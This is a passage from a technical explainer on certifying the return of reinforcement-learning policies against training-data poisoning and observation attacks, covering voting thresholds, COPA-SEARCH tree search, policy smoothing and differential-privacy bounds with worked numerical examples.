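The same formula turns a stability ratio into a bound on the return. On the ten-step road, a ratio of 90% means that $\varepsilon$ is at most 10%, so the loss is at most 0.1 × 10² = 10, which is the entire return. The same happens in any deterministic environment with a fixed start, where a single weak state makes $\varepsilon$ equal to $1/H$ and the bound on the loss equal to $H$. A tighter formula wouldn't help, because the weak state could be the first one and the wrong action there could be fatal, so a stability ratio below 100% guarantees nothing about the return by itself.

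Squared growth is the worst case. If the car can always get back on the road at the next step, each wrong action loses about one unit of reward, and by the performance difference lemma the total loss is about the number of wrong actions the poisoned policy takes. Whether an environment allows such quick recovery doesn't depend on the votes, so the thresholds give no information about it.

### Safe returns and unsafe actions

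The return can also be safe when few of the actions are. Suppose that turning off the road is fatal only at the bend. In the other nine states, it leads through a lay-by to the next state on the road, with no loss of reward. The vote is 48 to 2 at the bend and 26 to 24 in the other nine states, where the threshold is 1. At poisoning size 3, the stability ratio is only 10%, because an attacker may be able to change nine of the ten actions. The return still stays at 10 for any poisoning size up to 23.

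*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) makes a similar point about Pong, where most moves matter little until the ball nears the paddle. A certificate for the total reward can hold even if unimportant actions change, so it can cover stronger attacks than one that requires every action to stay the same.

Conversely, a high lower bound on the expected return doesn't rule out a catastrophic action. Wu and colleagues give braking for pedestrians as an example of a decision that needs a per-state certificate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at the tenth step on one trip in a hundred, and the poisoned policy doesn't brake. If the policy loses only that step's reward in the collision, the expected return falls from 10 to 9.99, so a certified lower bound of 9.9 would still hold.

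The hospital policy for loop diuretics has the same weakness. A lower bound of 80 on its undiscounted expected return keeps mortality below 10%. If mortality under the clean policy is 5.2%, as in the training records, poisoning could kill nearly another 4.8% of patients, or about one in 21, without violating that bound. Those patients could all belong to one group that the attacker chose.

Part of the problem is the reward function. If it deducted 1,000 points for a collision, the same failure to brake would reduce the car's expected return from 10 to about zero, and a certificate with a high minimum return would rule it out. But a developer can only penalize a disaster they have thought of beforehand. A per-state certificate also requires foresight, since someone must identify the critical states and check that the clean action in each is correct. For this reason, Liu and colleagues define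 both kinds of certificate, one for the policy's overall performance and one for keeping the agent out of catastrophic states.

### Total reward when the attacker alters what the policy sees

Other research considers attackers who tamper with the policy's observations while it is running, rather than with its training data. Early certificates against these attacks also worked step by step. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the guarantee fails at even one step, the resulting certificate for the total reward becomes vacuous or impractical to compute, so they certify the total reward directly.

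Their method, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy acts on it. The attacker may also shift each observation, as long as the shifts over the whole episode, taken together as one long vector, have a length of at most $B$. The attacker can watch the episode unfold and save the budget for the moments that matter most. If the smoothed policy reaches some total reward with probability $p$ when nobody interferes, then under any such attack it still does so with a probability of at least

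$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If a smoothed car completes all ten steps on 90% of trips and $B$ is half of $\sigma$, it completes them on at least 78% of trips under attack. Its expected return is then at least 7.8, even though any of its actions might change.

Researchers already had a formula like this for image classifiers, but its proof fails when the attacker adapts. Each shift can then depend on the noise in earlier observations, so the altered observations together no longer follow a Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that no strategy, adaptive or not, can push the probability below what an attacker could achieve by using the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation. That attack only shifts the mean of a Gaussian distribution, which is easy to analyse.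 They also construct an environment and a policy for which the bound is exact.

The certified reward of the smoothed agents was higher than the reward undefended agents achieved under attack, both in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a one-round version of Pong, which takes around 100 steps. In a full game of Pong, however, the certificates did not scale with the length of the game.

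Length causes trouble in a related framework from the researchers behind *COPA*. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CROP*, let the attacker shift every observation by up to $\epsilon$, so the total budget grows with the number of steps. One of their bounds on the expected return falls below the clean value by

$$(J_{\max}-J_{\min})\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{H}}{\sigma},$$

where $J_{\max}$ and $J_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible returns. If $\epsilon$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this is 25% of the range of returns for 10 steps and 80% for 100 steps. Beyond 157 steps the bound is empty. They describe it as loose and offer a tighter one for percentiles of the return, such as the median.

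*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) later improved the bounds on the average reward. Kumar and colleagues bound the probability that the reward passes each of several thresholds, which, according to Mu's group, discards information about the distribution of rewards. Mu's group instead bound how far an attack can shift the probability distribution over whole episodes, then use convex optimisation to find the lowest average reward within that bound. Their certified rewards are higher, and their method also covers attacks whose size is measured differently and attacks that alter the policy's actions.

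Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this approach to a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. In place of the average return they bound

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right],$$

where $X$ is the return and $\beta$ is a negative number, further from zero for a more cautious decision-maker. Take a car that earns 10 on 90% of trips and 3 on the rest. Its average return is 9.3, but with $\beta=-0.5$ this measure gives 7.1. Such a floor is harder to satisfy with a policy that does well on most trips and very badly on a few. Li and colleagues found that training for caution generally raised the certified floor, especially against stronger attacks, though too much caution lowered it again.

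None of these certificates covers poisoning. They compare how one policy acts on true observations and on altered ones, using added noise to make the two cases statistically similar. Poisoning changes the policy itself. The poisoned car on the mountain road receives correct observations of the bend and still turns off the road, and limiting how much observations can be altered doesn't limit how differently two policies act on the same observation. The budgets can't be converted into each other either, because one is a distance between observations and the other is a number of trajectories, each of which the attacker can rewrite completely. Applying the same idea to poisoning requires adding the noise to training, where the attack happens, as Liu and colleagues do.

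## Searching every trajectory an attacker could cause

The thresholds on the clean path show how long a poisoned policy must keep to that path, but not what happens after it leaves. If the environment is deterministic, a developer with a simulator can find out by following every path the poisoned policy could take and noting the lowest return. Wu and colleagues' COPA-SEARCH algorithm does this to produce the return certificates in *COPA*.

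A threshold shows when an action might change, but the search also has to establish which actions could replace it.

### Which actions an attacker can reach

At a given state, a *possible action set* $A(K)$ is a set of actions that always contains the poisoned policy's choice, for every poisoned dataset of size at most $K$. (The poisoning size is again the symmetric difference.) The full list of actions satisfies this definition, but a smaller set leaves fewer paths to follow. For simple voting, Wu and colleagues derive

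$$A(K)=\Big\{a:\ \sum_{a'\neq a}\max\big\{n_{a'}(s)-n_a(s)-K+\mathbf{1}[a'<a],\,0\big\}\le K\Big\}.$$

An attacker who changes $K$ trajectories can corrupt at most $K$ subpolicies, so action $a$ can receive at most $n_a(s)+K$ votes. For $a$ to be chosen, every other action must have no more votes than that, and at least one fewer if that action wins ties. Each term in the sum is the number of votes the attacker must take from one of the other actions. A corrupted subpolicy takes a vote from only one of them, so the attacker cannot make the policy choose $a$ if the sum exceeds $K$.

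Suppose ten subpolicies split 5, 3 and 2 between actions 1, 2 and 3, and ties go to the lower number.

| Action | Most votes at $K=1$ | Votes to take from rivals | Most votes at $K=2$ | Votes to take from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 4 | 2 |

At $K=1$ the attacker can change only one vote, so only action 1 can win. At $K=2$ any of the three actions can win. Even action 3, which started with the fewest votes, wins if two subpolicies switch to it from action 1, because the three actions then have 3, 3 and 4 votes.

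Adding up the votes over all rivals matters because an action must beat all of them at once. Suppose actions 1, 2 and 3 have 10, 9 and 1 of 20 votes. Five corrupted subpolicies could put action 3 ahead of action 1, by 6 votes to 5, or ahead of action 2, by 6 to 4, but putting it ahead of both takes seven. A formula that compared action 3 with each rival separately would therefore admit it too early, at $K=5$.

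The formula for TPARL, which pools votes over a fixed window, has this weakness. It admits an action if, for each rival action, corrupting some set of $K$ subpolicies could erase that rival's lead, even if the attacker would need a different set for each rival. The resulting set is valid because it includes every action an attacker could cause, but it may also include actions that no attacker could cause. The set for DPARL, which chooses its window length at each step, also includes actions that an attacker might cause by changing that choice, and it is not exact either.

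### Why an exact set is hard to compute for fixed windows

Wu and colleagues prove that finding the smallest valid set for TPARL is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

The proof starts from a well-known NP-complete problem called set cover. Given some elements, a collection of sets of those elements and a number $K$, can $K$ of the sets together contain every element? Wu and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a vote:

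- Each element becomes an action, and each set becomes a subpolicy that votes for every one of its elements at some step in the window.
- One further action, the target, starts with no votes.
- Extra subpolicies, each supporting a single element, bring every element's total to exactly $KW$ votes, where $W$ is the length of the window.

An attacker who corrupts $K$ subpolicies can give the target at most $KW$ votes, and the target loses ties, so the target can win only if every element's action loses at least one vote. Corrupting a set's subpolicy takes votes from the actions of all the elements in that set. Corrupting one of the extra subpolicies affects only one element, so it gives the attacker no easier way to win. The attacker therefore succeeds with $K$ subpolicies exactly when $K$ sets cover all the elements. With three elements, three sets and $K=2$, the window has nine steps, each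 element's action has 18 votes, and two corrupted subpolicies can give the target at most 18.

An attacker can quickly find the best way to change TPARL's action, but finding the best way to force a particular action is NP-complete. Wu and colleagues see this as a strength of TPARL. The protection is weak, since the proof concerns the hardest cases and uses a separate action for every element. Freeway has only three actions, so any target has just two rivals. A program can go through the 50 subpolicies one at a time, keep track of the two margins, and find the exact answer with little computation. A developer could use the same method to get an exact set for the certificate.

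For DPARL, they leave open whether anyone can compute an exact set in polynomial time.

### Growing the tree

Wu and colleagues had already used a tree search in *CROP*, against attackers who shift the policy's observations. The set of possible actions at each state in that search grows with the size of the shift. COPA-SEARCH uses the same kind of tree, but the set grows with the poisoning size instead.

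The search starts at $K=0$, where the only path is the clean one and the bound equals the clean return. At each state on this path, the algorithm computes the poisoning size at which another action becomes possible. It stores the new branch in a *priority queue*, a list from which it always takes the entry with the smallest poisoning size. Each entry contains the states visited so far, the new action, the poisoning size and the reward already collected.

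The algorithm then raises $K$ to the smallest size in the queue, opens the branches stored at that size and follows each one to the end of the episode. It splits the path again wherever $A(K)$ contains more than one action, and adds branches that need a larger $K$ to the queue. The new bound is the lowest return of any path in the tree. The algorithm repeats these steps until the queue is empty or $K$ reaches a preset limit. It can skip the sizes between one size in the queue and the next because no new action becomes possible there, so the bound stays the same.

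Suppose the ten-step mountain road has a side road at the bend, where the vote is 27 to 23. Turning off at the bend now loses only that step's reward and puts the car on the side road, which rejoins the main road after two steps. The vote for staying on the road is 31 to 19 at the start of the side road and 48 to 2 everywhere else. Turning off at any of these states sends the car over the edge.

On the clean path, the search finds that turning off becomes possible at size 3 at the bend and size 24 everywhere else. The search raises $K$ to 3 and sends the car down the side road, where the car misses one reward and finishes with 9. The search then finds that the car could leave the side road at size 7 and finish with 3. At size 24, the car could go over the edge at the first step.

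| Poisoning size | Bound from the search | Bound from rewards before the first weak state |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3–6 | 9 | 3 |
| 7–23 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 or more | 0 | 0 |

For poisoning sizes 3 to 6, the search certifies three times the return that the thresholds on the clean trajectory could. It can include rewards earned after an attack diverts the agent from that trajectory because it has also counted the votes at states along the alternative trajectory.

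If no reward is negative, the algorithm can also *prune* the tree. It drops a branch as soon as the reward collected on it equals or exceeds the lowest return found so far, because the rest of the branch can't lower the total. At size 24 in the example, the lowest return so far is 3, and every branch after the first three states has already collected at least 4, so the search needs to open only the branches at those three states. The search never has to reopen a dropped branch at a larger poisoning size, because the lowest return can't rise as $K$ grows.

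### Why the bound holds, and when it is too low

If the poisoning has size at most $K$, the poisoned policy's first action lies in $A(K)$, so the tree has a branch for it. In a deterministic environment, that action leads to a single next state, where the same reasoning applies, and so on to the end of the episode. The tree therefore contains the poisoned policy's whole path, unless pruning cut it off after it had collected enough reward. Either way, the policy's return can't be below the lowest one found. This bound holds with certainty because the vote counts are exact. The tree search in *CROP* gives only a probabilistic guarantee, because it estimates the policy's preferences from random samples.

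However, there may be no poisoned dataset that produces the path with the lowest return. Wu and colleagues list their return certificate for simple voting as tight, but the theorem they cite covers one state at a time. It shows that for any action in $A(K)$, some learning algorithm and some poisoned dataset of size at most $K$ lead to that action at that state. A path with several changed actions requires a single dataset that produces all of them, and one may not exist if the majorities at those states don't overlap enough.

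Suppose a car has three successive chances to brake for an obstacle, and braking at any one of them avoids a crash. Three subpolicies vote at each chance. Subpolicies 1 and 2 vote to brake at the first, 2 and 3 at the second, and 1 and 3 at the third. Each vote is 2 to 1, so an attacker who corrupts one subpolicy can change any one decision. But no subpolicy belongs to all three majorities, so corrupting only one always leaves at least one decision to brake. If a safe trip earns 10 and a crash earns 0, the true worst case at poisoning size 1 is 10. COPA-SEARCH certifies 0 because it treats each decision separately and so follows the path on which the car never brakes.

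The problem is specific to poisoning because a poisoner commits to one dataset before the episode begins, so it corrupts the same subpolicies throughout. In *CROP*, the attacker chooses a new shift at every step, and earlier choices don't restrict later ones.

The search could tighten the bound by checking whether some group of $K$ subpolicies accounts for all the changed actions on a path, and discarding the path if none does. This check is a covering problem similar to the one in the hardness proof, and the search would have to solve it repeatedly as the paths grew. Without this check, the gap between the bound and the true worst case is likely to be widest on long paths with many changed actions.

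### How quickly the tree grows

Wu and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\big(H\,|S_{\text{explored}}|\,(\log|S_{\text{explored}}|+|\mathcal{A}|\,T)\big),$$

where $|S_{\text{explored}}|$ is the number of states the search visits, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the time it takes to certify one state. The formula looks harmless because it puts all the difficulty into the number of states visited. In the worst case, that number grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for a certificate that assumes nothing about the environment beyond determinism.

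Breakout has four actions, so 75 steps allow up to $4^{75}$ sequences, or about $10^{45}$. The possible action sets rule out most of them at small poisoning sizes, but fewer as the poisoning size grows. With 50 partitions and DQN, the average threshold in Breakout was about 2.1, so at least 47% of the states had a threshold of 3 or less and therefore a second possible action at poisoning size 4. If the same share held over 75 steps, there would be 35 or more splits on the clean path alone, and 35 two-way splits make about 34 billion paths.

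Pruning doesn't help much when rewards are rare. In Freeway, the clean policy scores about one point every hundred steps. If the lowest return found so far is 3, the search must follow a typical branch for about 300 steps before pruning it.

Wu and colleagues therefore cut Freeway episodes to 400 steps and Breakout episodes to 75, but ran Highway for its full 30. They argue that short episodes are enough for their aim of comparing algorithms and voting rules. A developer can also stop the search at any time and keep the bounds for the poisoning sizes already finished.

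Like voting, the search works only with a short list of actions. It also needs a simulator that can return to a state in the middle of an episode to try another action. The search assumes a fixed starting state, but if an episode can start in any of a few states with known probabilities, the developer can run the search from each one and average the bounds.

### What the search has certified

As the poisoning size grows, the tree gains paths and loses none, so the certified return can only stay the same or fall. With DQN, simple voting and 50 partitions, Wu and colleagues report bounds that start at 4 in Freeway, 2 in Breakout and 28.31 in Highway. These starting values are the clean returns in the shortened episodes, and the bounds fall in steps as poisoning increases.

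Freeway tolerated larger poisoning sizes than the other two environments. Splitting the log into 50 parts instead of 30 gave stronger certificates. QR-DQN and C51 almost always did better than DQN. In Highway, C51 had the highest bounds at large poisoning sizes, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its larger share of states with high thresholds. Changing the episode length barely changed these rankings.

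Pooling votes over time raised the certified return in Freeway but not in Breakout or Highway, the same pattern as for the thresholds. DPARL's bounds were sometimes lower than TPARL's. Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker may be able to manipulate the choice of window, or that DPARL's possible action sets may be too large. The certified return is low in either case, even though the policy could be easy to attack in the first and quite safe in the second.

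Liu and colleagues point out that the highest returns COPA-SEARCH could certify were 5 in Freeway and 2 in Breakout. Both limits come mainly from the shortened episodes, because a certificate can't exceed what the clean policy earns in the steps it covers. Neither game deducts points, so a lower bound for the first 400 steps also holds for a longer episode. But that bound is very low for a longer episode, since Liu and colleagues' voting policies averaged 16.4 points in Freeway and 325.7 in Breakout. Highway is a better test of the method because the search covered whole episodes there and started from a return close to the maximum of about 30.

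COPA's guarantees also covered only small amounts of poisoning. According to Liu and colleagues, it could guarantee at least half the clean return with up to 0.008% of the trajectories poisoned in Freeway and up to 0.0075% in Breakout. In the logs that Wu and colleagues used, that would be about 10 and 16 trajectories, respectively.

### Environments with chance in them

These certificates apply to one fixed version of each game, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. Wu and colleagues propose extending the search to random environments by taking the same action in the same state many times and adding a branch for each next state that occurs with high probability. The resulting bound would hold with high probability, not with certainty.

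Sampling can miss rare outcomes, and the errors add up over an episode. If the missed outcomes have a combined probability of 1% at each step, up to 26% of 30-step episodes would leave the search tree at some point. The search would not cover the rewards after that point, so a valid bound on the expected return would have to use their lowest possible values.

The lowest return in the tree is also the wrong quantity when chance is involved, because it combines the worst attack with the worst luck. On the hospital ward, some patients die whatever the doctors do, so the lowest return would be −100 even without poisoning, against an expected return of 89.6. A bound on the expected return should take the minimum over the actions an attacker can cause and the average over what the environment does next. For simple voting, this can be done by working backwards from the end of the episode:

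$$V_t(s)=\min_{a\in A(K)}\Big(R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big),\qquad V_H(s)=0.$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $A(K)$ is the possible action set at $s$, and the value at the starting state is a lower bound on the poisoned policy's expected return. If the environment has few states, the calculation is easy and needs no tree. The ward model has 60 states and eight days, so there are 480 values to compute. But the formula requires the probability of every next state, so a list of the likely ones isn't enough. In a game whose states are images, the search would have to branch over random events as well as actions, and the tree is already too large with actions alone.

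Researchers have since used tree search for other certificates. *Certified Policy Smoothing For Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a tree search to find a lower bound on a team's total reward, which may change little when one agent's action changes. For poisoned logs, Liu and colleagues dropped tree search because it can't handle randomness or continuous actions, and bounded the expected return without tracing any paths.

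## A bound on expected return from differential privacy

Liu and colleagues add random noise during training, so one log can produce many different policies, each with some probability. Differential privacy sets a numerical limit on how much changing a few records can shift those probabilities, which also limits how much it can shift the average return.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people who contribute data. If a hospital publishes a result computed from its records, an outsider shouldn't be able to tell whether any one patient's record was included. The definition therefore requires every result to be almost equally likely with or without that record.

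Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The randomised training procedure $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies *approximate differential privacy* with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every set $S$ of possible policies,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2)\in S]+\delta.$$

The factor $e^\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely any outcome can become, and $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. (In this section, $\delta$ is this privacy parameter, and $\eta$ is the probability that a statistical estimate fails.) Suppose an attacker wants a policy that withholds diuretics from the oldest patients, and 2% of clean training runs produce such a policy by chance. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$, changing one record can raise that share to at most $1.65\times 2\%+0.1\%=3.4\%$, whatever the attacker writes in the record.

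*Rényi differential privacy* limits a weighted average of the probability ratios instead of allowing exceptions. For two distributions with densities $p$ and $q$, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ is

$$D_\alpha(P\|Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}dx,$$

and the definition requires $D_\alpha(\mathcal{M}(D_1)\|\mathcal{M}(D_2))\le\varepsilon$. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that the change makes much more likely. The definition implies

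$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_1)\in S]\le\big(e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2)\in S]\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Rényi privacy suits neural networks because training takes many small steps, and the costs of the steps at a given order simply add up.

### Training with clipped, noisy updates

A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters along a gradient, the direction that most reduces its error on a batch of data. A forged transition with an enormous reward can produce an enormous gradient. Against attackers who change single transitions, Liu and colleagues use the *sampled Gaussian mechanism*, which changes each step as follows:

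1. Include each transition in the batch with a small probability $q$.
2. Compute each included transition's gradient and shorten it to length $C$ if it is longer.
3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter.
4. Adjust the network with the noisy result.

Shortening, or *clipping*, prevents any one transition from moving the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. Sampling also helps because each transition enters few batches. In the experiments, the logs held 2 million transitions and the batches averaged 32, so a given transition entered about one batch in 62,500.

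Altering a transition removes one clipped gradient and adds another, which can move the sum by up to $2C$. Liu and colleagues count an alteration as one change, which is safe only if the privacy calculation allows for a shift of this size.

Clipping individual gradients gives little protection against an attacker who rewrites whole trajectories, because a trajectory of 2,000 transitions contributes up to 2,000 gradients. Liu and colleagues therefore adapt DP-FedAvg, a method designed to protect each user when many users' devices train a shared model. For every sampled trajectory, they copy the current network, train the copy on that trajectory alone and clip the resulting parameter change to length $C$. They then average the clipped changes and add noise. An attacker who rewrites an entire trajectory still controls only one clipped change per training step.

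There are far fewer trajectories than transitions, so the influence of each trajectory is harder to hide. The Freeway log held 976 trajectories, so with batches of 32, about one training step in 30 would use any given trajectory. Using each trajectory more often raises $\varepsilon$, as does training for longer. Adding more noise lowers $\varepsilon$ but usually produces a worse policy.

### From one changed record to many

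The definition covers one changed record, but it extends to $r$ records by changing them one at a time. For two records, applying the inequality twice gives

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_0)\in S]\le e^{2\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D_2)\in S]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta,$$

where $D_0$ is the clean log and $D_2$ has two changed records. After $r$ changes, the parameters have become

$$\varepsilon_r=r\varepsilon,\qquad \delta_r=\delta\,\frac{e^{r\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

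This extension is called *group privacy*. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.00001 for one record, they are 0.5 and 0.00065 for 50 records, 1 and 0.0017 for 100, and 2 and 0.0064 for 200. Although $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to the number of records $r$, the guarantee depends on $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the protection weakens exponentially as $r$ increases.

The rule holds for any private procedure, but for clipped, noisy gradients we can calculate the effect of $r$ changed records directly. If a batch contains all $r$ of them, they can move the sum by $rC$, which has the same effect as changing one record with noise $r$ times smaller. In a step that uses every record, the bound on the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ is $\alpha r^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so it is a hundred times larger for ten changed records than for one.

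Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used a direct calculation of this kind to certify classifiers' predictions. They reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that the calculation wrongly assumes that $r$ records together can move the sum no further than one record can. The corrected version replaces the sampling probability $q$ with $1-(1-q)^r$ and the noise level $\sigma$ with $\sigma/r$.

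The later work on return cites the 2023 paper but doesn't state which group-privacy formula produced its numbers. It also omits the values of $\varepsilon$ and the number of training steps, so a reader can't recompute the bounds. If it used the uncorrected formula, its certified poisoning sizes may be too large. The theorem on return is unaffected because it takes $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as given.

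### From private training to a bound on the return

Using differential privacy to bound an expected value under poisoning goes back to Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. They considered an attacker who tries to minimize the expected value of some quantity, such as the distance between the learned model and a model the attacker prefers. They proved that if the quantity is never negative and $\delta=0$, an attacker who changes $r$ records can't reduce its expected value below $e^{-r\varepsilon}$ times the expected value on clean data. Reducing it to $1/\tau$ of the clean value therefore takes at least $(\ln\tau)/\varepsilon$ changes. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ per record, halving it takes at least 70 changes.

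The certificate for return holds against an attacker who knows the whole dataset, the training procedure and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise actually drawn. A developer who trained with a random seed that the attacker could predict would lose the guarantee.

Liu and colleagues apply the argument to return. Let $C(\pi)$ be the average return of one trained policy over the randomness of the environment. Training is also random, so $C(\pi)$ varies between training runs, and $J(\pi)$ is its average over those runs. Assume returns lie between 0 and a known maximum $b$.

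The proof has two steps. The first uses the *post-processing* property: anything computed from the output of a private procedure, without going back to the data, has the same privacy guarantee. $C(\pi)$ depends on the log only through the trained policy, so it qualifies. For every number $t$,

$$\Pr[C(\pi)>t]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[C(\tilde\pi)>t]+\delta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the values for $r$ changes.

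The second step turns these probabilities into averages. The average of a quantity between 0 and $b$ is the integral, from 0 to $b$, of the probability that it exceeds $t$. Integrating both sides gives $J(\pi)\le e^{\varepsilon}J(\tilde\pi)+b\delta$, and rearranging gives the theorem:

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\delta\big).$$

Ma and colleagues had already proved this inequality for one changed record and a general bounded cost.

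If the clean expected return is 87 out of a possible 100 and $\delta=0.001$, the bound is $0.607\times(87-0.1)=52.7$ at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and 32.0 at $\varepsilon=1$.

The horizon doesn't appear in the formula, although a longer episode may raise the maximum return $b$. Unlike a collection of per-state certificates, the guarantee covers the whole trained policy, including its behavior in states the clean policy never visits. The proof also works with random environments and continuous actions, because it treats the whole episode as part of computing $C(\pi)$.

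The Rényi version follows the same route. Integrating its inequality requires Hölder's inequality, because the probability now has an exponent, and the result is

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(b^{-1/\alpha}J(\pi)\big)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}=b\,e^{-\varepsilon}\left(\frac{J(\pi)}{b}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}.$$

With $J=87$, $b=100$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\alpha=10$, this gives 52.0. This is close to 52.7, but the two kinds of $\varepsilon$ measure different things, so the two guarantees may not be equally strong. The Rényi bound is positive whenever the clean return is, whereas the approximate-DP bound falls to zero once $b\delta$ reaches $J$.

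For returns between a negative number $a$ and a positive number $b$, Liu and colleagues split the return into gains and losses. Let $J^+$ be the average return when negative returns count as zero, and $J^-$ the average size of the losses when positive returns count as zero, so that $J=J^+-J^-$. Then

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge e^{-\varepsilon}\big(J^+-b\delta\big)-\big(e^{\varepsilon}J^-+|a|\,\delta\big).$$

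The Rényi version similarly combines a lower bound on the gains with an upper bound on the losses.

On the hospital ward, where survival earns 100 and death −100, $J^+$ is 94.8 and $J^-$ is 5.2 without discounting. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$, the formula gives $57.4-8.7=48.8$ after rounding, compared with a clean return of 89.6. A return of 48.8 corresponds to 25.6% mortality.

This bound is far too pessimistic. The first term allows survival to fall to 57.4%, and the second allows mortality to rise to 8.7%. These rates add up to only 66%, but they must add up to 100% because every patient either survives or dies.

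### A higher bound when the clean policy is good

The privacy guarantee also limits mortality directly. If 5.2% of patients die under clean training, at most $1.65\times5.2\%+0.1\%=8.7\%$ die under poisoned training. At least 91.3% therefore survive, so the expected return is at least $91.3-8.7$, or about 82.7 without intermediate rounding. This raises the bound from 48.8 to 82.7 under the same privacy guarantee.

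The same reasoning works for any bounded return. The *shortfall*, $b$ minus the return, also lies between 0 and $b$, and its average under clean training is $b-J(\pi)$. Swapping the roles of the clean and poisoned logs in the integrated inequality shows that poisoning can raise the average shortfall to at most $e^{\varepsilon}(b-J(\pi))+b\delta$. Therefore

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge b-e^{\varepsilon}\big(b-J(\pi)\big)-b\delta.$$

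Liu and colleagues prove the upper bound on an average that this requires, but their theorem on return uses only the lower bound. Ma and colleagues' result for costs that are never positive also provides the required bound, because the return minus $b$ is such a cost.

Both bounds are valid, so a developer can compute both and keep the higher one. The table compares them for a clean return of 87 out of 100 and $\delta=0.001$.

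| $\varepsilon$ for the whole attack | Bound from the return | Bound from the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 52.7 | 78.5 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.8 |

The first bound multiplies the return by $e^{-\varepsilon}$, which is expensive when the return is high. The second multiplies the shortfall by $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is cheap when the shortfall is small. Setting them equal shows that the second is higher when

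$$\frac{J(\pi)}{b}>\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

For small $\delta$ this is almost exactly $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ of the maximum, which is 62% at $\varepsilon=0.5$, 73% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 88% at $\varepsilon=2$. The advantage therefore depends on knowing a realistic maximum. If a developer sets $b$ at 1,000 because the highest possible score is unknown, a policy that earns 87 has a shortfall of 913 and the second bound is useless.

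### Five hundred episodes from fifty policies

Both bounds start from $J(\pi)$, whose exact value is unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate it by training 50 policies on the clean log, each with fresh noise, and running each policy for 10 episodes in an untampered environment, which gives $m=500$ returns.

They allow for sampling error with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It compares the observed share of returns at or below each value $x$ with the true probability. With a probability of at least $1-\eta$, the two differ by no more than

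$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2m}}$$

at every $x$ at once. For $m=500$ and $\eta=0.001$, this margin is 0.087. Taking it off the probability of exceeding $x$, for every $x$ between 0 and $b$, lowers the estimate of the average by up to $0.087b$. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign of the margin reversed, which would give an upper limit on $J$ instead of a lower one.) If the 500 episodes average 87 out of 100, the developer can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $J(\pi)$ is at least 78.3.

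The inequality requires independent samples, but ten episodes played by one policy are not independent samples of $J$. They share the noise from one training run, so if that run went badly, all ten returns are likely to be low. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, a deterministic policy would earn the same return ten times, so the 500 returns would provide only 50 independent samples.

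A cautious developer would average each policy's ten episodes and treat the average as one sample. The margin for 50 samples is $0.28b$. The table shows how this margin affects the bounds at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$ when the observed average is 87.

| Treatment of the estimate | Lower limit on clean $J$ | Bound from the return | Bound from the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $J$ known exactly | 87.0 | 52.7 | 78.5 |
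| 500 independent samples | 78.3 | 47.4 | 64.1 |
| 50 independent samples | 59.4 | 36.0 | 33.0 |

The shortfall bound suffers more because it multiplies the estimation error by $e^{\varepsilon}$ instead of $e^{-\varepsilon}$. With only 50 samples, its advantage disappears.

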